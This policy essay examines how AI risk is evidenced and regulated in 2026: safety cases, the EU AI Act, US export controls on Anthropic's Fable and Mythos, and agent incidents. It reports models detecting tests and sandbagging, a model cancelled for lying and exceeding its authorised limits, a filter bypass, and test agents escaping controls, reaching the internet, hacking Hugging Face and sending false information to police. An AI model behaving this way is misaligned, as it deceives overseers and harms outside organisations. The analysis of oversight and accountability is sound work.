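Anthropic has published something close to a safety case, a pilot report on the risk that Opus 4 might sabotage its users or developers (Anthropic, 2025). METR, an independent evaluation group, reviewed the argument, and Anthropic published the review with the report. No release depended on the outcome, because the company had already decided that Opus 4 was below the relevant threshold. A later risk report on Opus 4.6 covered several threats in turn, describing Anthropic's safeguards and its overall assessment.

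A safety case shifts the burden of persuasion only if someone other than its author can reject it. A nuclear regulator can refuse a licence when the safety case fails. METR could criticise Anthropic's report, but the company was free to disagree.

### Companies that mark their own work

Developers often lack a test hard enough for their newest models. *Section 2* says that Mythos Preview reached the top of the scale on many of Anthropic's concrete tests, which left more of the assessment to judgment. When a model gets nearly every question right, the test can no longer help rule out the danger. When MCNAIR reviewed Mythos 5.1, it believed that Anthropic's newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May, before either Mythos 5 or Opus 5 was released.

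Models can also detect that they are being tested. In a 2025 study, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts of both tests and ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model would identify the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model that can detect a test might behave well only during the test, or answer badly to hide an ability, the sandbagging that Bengio and colleagues describe.

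Requiring the company to rule out the danger does not solve this problem. A model that deliberately fails a test (sandbagging) gets a low score with a narrow margin of error, and so does a model whose abilities were poorly elicited. To check for sandbagging, testers can make their tests look more like ordinary use, or train the model further on the task to see whether its score jumps. Both methods need time and deep access to the model, so an outsider with a few days of black-box access can do little of this checking.

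The company can also change the standard. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released Opus 4 under ASL-3, it said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4, but its public policy still did not define that level. Nine months later it adopted a version of the policy that relies less on such thresholds. Revising a policy is reasonable when the old tests have stopped working, but the company decides when to revise it, often just as a model approaches the old limit.

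Safeguards can change too. In August 2026 Anthropic changed Fable 5's filters to block about 85% fewer biology requests, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The company wanted to stop turning away harmless questions, and it still blocked sensitive work such as virology and toxicology. That may well have been the right balance, since a filter that blocks ordinary biology hinders legitimate work. But a safety case that relied on the old filters would need fresh evidence for the new ones.

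David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and supervised the safety reports for 12 launches. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reports that he also led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework. He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026.

Robinson argued that OpenAI relied on trial and error, releasing products and then fixing problems as they appeared. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as systems became more capable. He praised his former colleagues but said the company, as it rushed from launch to launch, was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". He wanted AI companies to learn from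 nuclear power plants, where slow planning and layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), Robinson thought the problem was the company's culture rather than a missing rule. Since he had helped to write a safety framework himself, his view casts doubt on the hope that a better-worded one would fix self-measurement. Still, his account is one employee's judgment of how much care was enough, and it doesn't establish that any particular report was wrong.

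OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

OpenAI could also point to its decision that same week to cancel the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it expected to be a major improvement on its predecessor (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI confirmed that internal tests had raised concerns about whether the model stayed within its authorised limits and reported its own actions accurately, according to Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026). The company gave up a valuable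 release because of a problem its own tests had found. If it had launched the model anyway, California could have penalised it only if the launch broke OpenAI's own framework.

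## The EU AI Act and its presumption of risk that a developer may rebut

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the largest models to look for dangers, whereas California's law and the companies' own frameworks largely let developers decide how hard to look. Once a model's training uses more than a set amount of computation, the Act presumes that the model could cause large-scale harm. A developer who disagrees has to persuade the European Commission, the EU's executive.

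### How the presumption works

The Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which means a risk of widespread harm, for example to public health or security, that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission's current text of *Article 51* puts a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

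Article 51 presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities unless its developer shows otherwise. California's threshold is ten times higher. Without the presumption, if the Commission had to prove that a model had these capabilities before it could demand tests, it would face the same circular problem as EPA, needing test results to justify requiring the tests.

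*Article 52* requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notice, the developer may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. If the developer can't demonstrate this, the Commission must reject the arguments. The developer therefore has both the burden of production and the burden of persuasion. The Act gives no numerical standard of proof, but its wording suggests that the developer loses a doubtful case.

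### A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations

Suppose a company plans a model with 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and 16.7 trillion tokens of training text. (A token is a word or part of a word.) A common estimate allows six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.67 × 10¹³) ≈ 2 × 10²⁵

The company commits to this plan on 1 March, starts training on 1 April and trains at a steady pace for 100 days. The model will pass 10²⁵ operations around 20 May, but the notice is due by 15 March because the company has known since 1 March that the model will pass that number.

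The company believes its model is harmless because most of the training text consists of European legal and administrative documents. To rebut the presumption, it would need to show that the model is well behind the best ones at, for example, biology, hacking and working without supervision. The most convincing evidence would be results from tests with thorough elicitation, but on 15 March the company has no model to test. It can offer only a description of the training data, results from smaller models trained on similar text, and a forecast. Article 52 provides for the company to submit its arguments with the notice and mentions no later opportunity. Early notice gives officials advance warning, but it also makes the company's rebuttal hard to support.

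The Commission decides whether to accept the arguments. Article 52 sets no deadline for that decision and does not suspend the developer's duties in the meantime, so the company should assume that they apply. It may still release the model while it waits, because the Act does not require advance permission. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties no longer apply. If it rejects them, the duties remain and the model belongs on a public list of models with systemic risk. Article 52 lets a developer ask for reassessment after six months, with new reasons, only if the Commission designated the model by its own decision, so the company in the example would not have that right.

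A developer that wants to rebut the presumption still gains from a weak test, but it no longer gains from having no test, because if it submits nothing it must carry out the full set of duties, including testing.

### What the developer must do

Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the developer's four main duties. The developer must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including tests in which people try to make it misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development. It must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and it must protect the model and its hardware against attack.

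The reference to the state of the art makes this requirement stricter than California's law, under which a company can comply by promising a weak test and running it. But most dangerous capabilities don't have standard tests yet. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) fills part of the gap with a chapter on safety and security, written by independent experts. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called that chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

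The Code is voluntary. Under Article 55, developers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a European standard replaces it. A developer that follows neither the Code nor such a standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of meeting the same duties, so refusing to sign the Code does not shift the burden to the regulator.

Under the Code, the developer decides in advance how much risk it will accept. It divides each systemic risk into tiers, usually defined by what a model can do, and goes ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable after allowing a safety margin for uncertainty. METR (2025), the group that reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage, published a template for such a framework that includes a section on when the developer expects to reach the higher tiers.

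Suppose a developer sets its danger line at a score of 60% on a biology test and believes that poor elicitation could hide up to 15 points of ability. It should then accept the model without safeguards only if the score is below 45%. A model that scores 50% needs safeguards, although it has not reached the danger line. Uncertainty therefore counts against the developer, much as it did when Anthropic first applied its "cannot rule out" rule. The weakness is that the developer proposes both the danger line and the margin. The Code fixes neither, although the AI Office sees the developer's reasoning and can object.

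According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, the Code also requires that qualified independent evaluators assess the model for systemic risk and that the developer give them adequate access. This can include access to the model's internal signals, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.

A developer can go without outside evaluators only if it has made reasonable efforts and can't find any, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. In broad terms, the new model must raise no new kinds of risk, score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, and have no known differences that would make it more dangerous.

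This is a version of the read-across that REACH allows for similar chemicals. It sensibly spares developers from repeating a full assessment for every minor update. But the comparison is unreliable when the older model already scores near the top of the benchmarks. If both models score 98%, the new one can meet the condition while being far more capable. The exception also exempts some developers from publishing summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, so outsiders may have little chance to question the comparison.

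Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign, so it has to satisfy the Commission by other means.

### What the Commission can demand

Article 91 lets the European Commission demand documents and information. *Article 92* lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. It may do this if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate the risks of a model already classed as posing systemic risk. Article 93 lets it ask a developer to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

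The burden of evidence moves during this process:

| Question | Who must produce the evidence | What happens if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Does a model above 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risk? | The developer, if it says no | The extra duties apply |
| Does a smaller model? | The Commission, unless the developer's own tests reveal it | The extra duties do not apply |
| Has the developer dealt with the risk? | The developer | It can sell the model but may face a fine |
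| Must the developer add further safeguards? | The Commission | The model stays on sale as it is |

For the last step, Article 93 requires the Commission's own evaluation to have raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The EU therefore presumes enough risk to make a developer test its model, but not to keep the model off the market. REACH is stricter about market entry, since a company can't sell a chemical without a dossier.

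Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual sales, or €15 million if that is higher. If the release in the earlier example is worth €1 billion, the developer gains €40 million by not testing. A company with €20 billion in annual sales could face a fine of €600 million, so even a 7% chance of that fine would outweigh the gain. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far smaller than the gain. However, the threat depends on officials being able to recognise a missing or inadequate test.

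### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Models already on the market when the duties began generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. It did not delay enforcement against developers of general-purpose models, which began on 2 August, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported. The Commission's online text marks the passages the Omnibus changed, and none are marked in Articles 51, 52 or 92. A separate regulation with detailed rules for evaluations and fines came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing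 Act*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers whose models pose systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

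The European Commission's guidance page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal compliance talks as "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where talks are not sufficient. Talks can produce answers quickly, but they let the developer choose much of what it shows.

After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations during tests in the summer, both companies voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Virkkunen said the Commission's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

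A Commission spokesman had already raised the possibility of a recall on 11 September, when he told AI companies to "get their house in order" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). But a spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information". It had therefore not yet used its power to test either company's models in this case.

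Access has also been slow. In June, Virkkunen said that, starting in August, developers would have to give the Commission access to models where necessary, as Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe. The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model only after a delay of months, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). Such a delay matters more for AI than for chemicals, because the developer may have a stronger model by the time officials can test the old one.

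The AI Office had 145 staff in July, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Associated Press reported that another 38 people were joining (McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*), but Soares found that these posts were only a Commission proposal and depended on the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That seems right, because 38 safety staff could examine a handful of developers closely, though they would struggle to repeat all the developers' tests.

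The legal dispute over the summer's incidents may be harder to resolve than the staffing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Lawyers told Euronews that the Act therefore does not cover internal testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

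Both sides have some support in the text. Article 55 covers risks that "may stem from the development" of a model, and Article 52 can require notice before training begins, which would make little sense if the law covered nothing that happened before release. But the duty to assess development risks may not extend to a model that never goes on sale. The European Commission's *General FAQ* indicates that the rules can apply to a model used internally if that use is essential to a product or service for others. A model used only to run experiments inside the company could still not be covered.

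### Whether computation is a good trigger

The amount of computation used to train a model doesn't measure how much harm the model could do. As critics of California's bill warned, more efficient training can let dangerous models fall below a fixed threshold. A company could also avoid the presumption by stopping training at 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, even though its model would be barely weaker than one just over the threshold.

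Defenders reply that no better measure is available early enough. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces the Act's explanation that training takes considerable planning and developers allocate the computing power in advance, so they can know before training that a model will cross the threshold. A trigger based on dangerous capabilities would depend on a test that the developer might skip or weaken. Computation is also harder to understate than capability, because chips, electricity use and invoices provide evidence of it.

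How much the objection matters depends on what the trigger does. Suppose there are 1,000 general-purpose models, of which 20 are dangerous, and 78 were trained with more than 10²⁵ operations:

| | Today | After training methods improve |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models above the line | 18 of 78 | 10 of 70 |
| Chance that a model above the line is dangerous | 23% | 14% |
| Dangerous models below the line | 2 of 922 | 10 of 930 |
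| Chance that a model below the line is dangerous | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Banning every model above the threshold would ban 60 harmless models to stop 18 dangerous ones. Only requiring tests of those models would find 90% of the dangerous ones by examining fewer than 8% of the total. Computation is therefore a reasonable basis for deciding who must look for a danger, though a poor one for deciding whether the danger exists. In the second column, half the dangerous models fall below the threshold, so it needs regular revision. Article 51 requires the Commission to change it when necessary to keep up with the technology, but it was still 10²⁵ in July 2026. Lowering it would catch more dangerous models but require many more assessments.

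The Commission can also designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as its number of users. The Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, can prompt a designation with a formal alert if a simple majority of its members agrees, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. But the earlier circularity partly returns, because the Article 92 power to investigate systemic risks covers only models already classed as having them. To test a smaller model, the Commission would have to argue that it was checking whether the developer had broken another duty, such as the duty to notify the Commission of high-impact capabilities.

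## The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models

The European Commission can order extra safeguards on a model only after its own evaluation has raised a serious concern. The United States has no comparable federal law on frontier models, but in June 2026 its Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models offline about a day after the White House learned of a weakness in one model's safeguards. The public version stayed offline for 18 days while Anthropic worked to reassure officials.

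### An order that ruled out licensing

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump had signed an executive order that relied on developers' cooperation. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and decide what level of ability would make a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models qualified. Developers could volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

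Trump expressly declined to authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Developers could still release models by default, and those that stayed out of the scheme broke no law. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had hesitated over even this voluntary scheme, abruptly postponing a nearly identical draft in late May.

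The scheme would have given officials evidence before a release, although developers might not have known what standard they had to meet, since the tests were classified. But the tests weren't due until August, and Anthropic released its new models on 9 June.

### From release to shutdown in four days

Anthropic's Mythos models are better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work, and Fable 5, the more heavily filtered version, to the public. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and officials had not objected.

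Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, then found a way round some of Fable's filters. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) differs slightly, citing a source who said Amazon was answering a request for feedback. At least five other companies also called officials. WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that the White House asked the NSA to help review the problem, and that the agency believed users could strip away Fable's safeguards.

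The two sides disagree about what happened next. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. A source close to the company denied any refusal to fix the weakness, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

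At 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. It faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 pm it had shut both models down for everyone.

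### What Anthropic saw and what it disputed

That night Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that Lutnick had given no specific details of his concern and that the government had so far supplied only "verbal evidence" of a narrow weakness. Anthropic had, however, read a report that it believed lay behind the order. It replied that the method had exposed a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. Testers inside and outside the government had also spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

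Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Fable had, in one case, produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. In Anthropic's later tests, every other model that it tried could produce the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, a much weaker Anthropic model. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, according to a Reuters story in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

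If Anthropic's comparisons are right, the reported method gave attackers almost nothing new. But the comparisons don't rule out a wider bypass, which would matter more for Fable than for a weaker model because Fable's filters hold back greater abilities. An administration official made roughly this argument to Axios, saying that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of Mythos. Officials also told FOX Business that the method had already unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Anthropic says it unlocked none of the hacking abilities unique to Mythos. Lutnick's letter contained no facts that could settle what the method had unlocked.

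### The standard Commerce applied

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies his two legal grounds. One is a 2018 law that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that applies when there is an "unacceptable risk" that a product will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

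"Unacceptable risk" is a loose standard. Officials don't have to prove that anyone has misused the product or show that the risk reaches a set probability. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

It is also uncertain whether the regulation applies. Someone who sends Fable a question gets an answer but no copy of the model, and Commerce had advised companies for years that this kind of remote use of software was not an export. Mayer Brown saw a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence but called a worldwide restriction on these grounds unprecedented. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

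On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick what "evidentiary thresholds" he had applied. They also asked whether the department had tested every model against the same standard, and whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce. Anthropic says CAISI later tested the original and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily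 strong". If so, it is hard to see what CAISI could have found in June to justify the order, unless officials thought even very strong safeguards were inadequate for a model this capable.

### What ended the controls

Anthropic's technical staff met officials in Washington within days. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, the government insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts say no known method can achieve that, so the demand would have amounted to a permanent ban.

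The government settled for less on 26 June, when Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 approved American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were now in place, but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed his concerns. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because the government could choose who used it.

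Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to give the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so officials could test both before a broad release. It also promised to tell officials promptly about serious bypasses and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

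The 99% figure is good evidence that Anthropic had fixed the problem Amazon found, but weak evidence about methods nobody has discovered yet. Early access is the more useful concession, because it lets the government look for other weaknesses itself.

Commerce can bring the controls back "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Lutnick's letter sets no criteria for restoring the controls and offers no notice, hearing or appeal. When Axios asked in September whether he trusted Amodei, Lutnick replied, "We trust Anthropic. They've done what we asked" (Axios' *Lutnick* (2026)). Another developer can't tell from that answer what evidence would satisfy him.

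### How the burden moved

| Decision | Who had to produce the evidence | What happened if nobody did |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing the models on 9 June | The government, if it objected | The models went on sale |
| Imposing controls on 12 June | Commerce, which judged its own evidence | No controls |
| Lifting them by 30 June | Anthropic | The models stayed offline |
| Imposing them again | Commerce, on the same terms | The models stay on sale |

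Commerce formally had the burden on 12 June, as EPA did when it tried to ban asbestos. But EPA had to publish its evidence and defend it in court, where it lost. Commerce could act before showing its evidence to anyone outside the government, and once it had acted, the models stayed off the market by default until there was an agreement.

Anthropic had some chance to reply when Amodei and his colleagues argued their case by telephone on 12 June, but officials were "unmoved" because they felt they had "proof", according to a Politico account summarised in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. However, Anthropic may not have heard all of the officials' concerns. The *Washington Post* reported that the NSA had wanted emergency controls even before Fable's release, and that officials had lost trust in Anthropic over which organisations could use an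 earlier Mythos model. These included a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic says officials never raised possible Chinese access when they discussed the controls, according to a Semafor report cited in Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines*.

### Speed as a reason to accept thin evidence

The case for acting quickly is that a government can restore access to a model within hours but can't undo a cyberattack. If Fable's safeguards really had failed, attackers could have used the model while a hearing on the evidence was under way.

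Suppose officials see a 10% chance that a newly reported weakness is serious, and that checking it will take two days. Each day offline costs 1 if the weakness is harmless, and each day online costs 19 if it is serious, which gives the same 5% threshold as before. The expected costs over those two days are:

Restrict during the check: 0.9 × 2 × 1 = 1.8

Leave the model online: 0.1 × 2 × 19 = 3.8

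The government should restrict first, even though the weakness is probably harmless. Now suppose the check lowers the probability to 1%. Over the remaining 16 of the 18 days, the costs are:

Keep the model offline: 0.99 × 16 × 1 = 15.8

Put it back online: 0.01 × 16 × 19 = 3.0

The need to act quickly can therefore justify a restriction based on thin evidence, but only for as long as a proper check takes. It can't justify delaying the check or keeping the restriction after a reassuring result. In June the government and Anthropic disagreed about what the evidence meant, and nobody independent of both was responsible for settling the question within a few days.

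The calculation also assumes that taking the model offline prevents the harm. If attackers can do the same thing with another public model, the 19 should be much smaller. The government needed to compare Fable with other models to know how much protection taking it offline would provide, and Anthropic's tests suggest the comparison was possible within two weeks.

### The objection from law and due process

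Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) argues that the process was a serious problem even if the decision was justified. He writes that officials improvised with powers not designed for frontier models, and that there was "no due process for the affected company". He wants Congress to legislate instead.

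Other critics focused on the directive's contradiction of Trump's order. In *The Fable Fiasco*, the R Street Institute, a think tank, said the directive amounted to the mandatory preclearance that Trump had disclaimed, with even less process than the voluntary scheme. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the government's legal authority "facially plausible" but called the letter "standardless".

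The objection is stronger because the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, a decision the company was fighting in court. The controls may have been unrelated to that dispute, but without a published standard or the same tests for every developer, outsiders couldn't distinguish a security decision from a punishment. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as a law makes the process transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

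The need for speed was a reason to postpone the hearing, but Commerce could still have provided due process without a long delay. It could have imposed the same restriction on 12 June, shared its evidence with Anthropic in confidence, and had an independent panel review the decision within a week.

### Evidence from outside the company

Amazon could find the weakness because it needed only the product Anthropic was selling. Tests of safeguards, unlike tests for dangerous capabilities, can use the public version because that is what attackers will use. Governments could therefore gather much of this evidence by paying outsiders to attack released models, though the public would already be exposed to any weakness they found.

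Anthropic responded by starting a programme through which researchers can submit possible bypasses of Fable's cybersecurity filters. It also began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating how serious a bypass is. The first criterion is how much more an attacker can do with the bypass than with existing tools. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score low on that criterion. Because developers are writing the scale, somebody else will need to apply it.

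The controls could also discourage developers from publishing what they find. Anthropic had publicly warned how dangerous Mythos was, and officials then used Mythos as the bar for deciding which models to worry about. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word" (quoted in Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). This is close to Wagner's "penalty for knowledge", since a developer that had measured or published less might have escaped attention. The classified tests that Trump ordered could reduce the advantage of measuring or publishing less if the NSA applied them to every leading model, but developers don't have to submit their models.

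Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route. OpenAI had already limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to trusted partners at the government's request. Kessler's threat gives other developers a strong reason to let officials test their models early. But they have less reason to expect protection in return, because Anthropic worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards before release and still lost the model three days after it.

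## The AI agent incidents of 2026, who detected them and who was told

Amazon could find the weakness in Fable because it had the same product as any other customer. Outsiders can't investigate in the same way when a developer's AI agents misbehave during training or testing, because the logs stay inside the company. In the summer of 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, and one sent false information to the police. The dates on which the developers and outsiders found out give a rough measure of how long a risk can stay private.

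| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Date of the event | 11–13 July | 18 June | 18 July |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| When the developer knew | 20 July, after earlier warnings | By 12 August | 28 September |
| When it told the organisation affected | 20 July | 10 September | 7 October |
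| When government learned | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | 11 September, when agency staff first saw the email | 7 October, as the police are part of the city government |
| When the public learned | 16 July of the attack, 21 July of OpenAI's role | 24 September | 9 October |
| Law requiring the developer to report | None clearly applied | None clearly applied | None clearly applied |
| Days from the event to the developer's notice | 9 | 84 | 81 |
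| Days of that before the developer knew | 9 | 55 | 72 |

California officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's reporting threshold, and lawyers disagree about whether the EU's duty to report serious incidents covers internal testing. Australia had no dedicated AI safety law, though its government hopes to introduce one in 2027.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

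OpenAI was measuring the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with some safeguards switched off, when the models broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company detected the intrusion itself, partly by using AI to sort its security alerts, and reported it to law enforcement. Hugging Face could tell that AI agents were responsible but not who they belonged to.

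The day after Hugging Face published that notice, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity on their own network. They didn't connect it with Hugging Face until 20 July, when they asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials they had found. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI therefore needed evidence from Hugging Face to discover its own part in the attack.

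OpenAI had missed several earlier chances to intervene. According to its technical report, one of its teams noticed in late May that agents were communicating without authorisation and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. Staff traced a monitoring alert on 27 June to a hacking test, but the responders on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July a second alert led staff to discover that agents had taken control of an internal system. They repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet.

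OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders handling the July problem did not know the significance of what the other team had seen in May. If a company knows whatever any of its teams has found, OpenAI knew about six weeks before the attack that agents were getting round its controls. It knew much later if knowing requires somebody with the authority to stop the tests to understand the problem. A law whose reporting deadline runs from when the developer "knows" has to define which of these counts.

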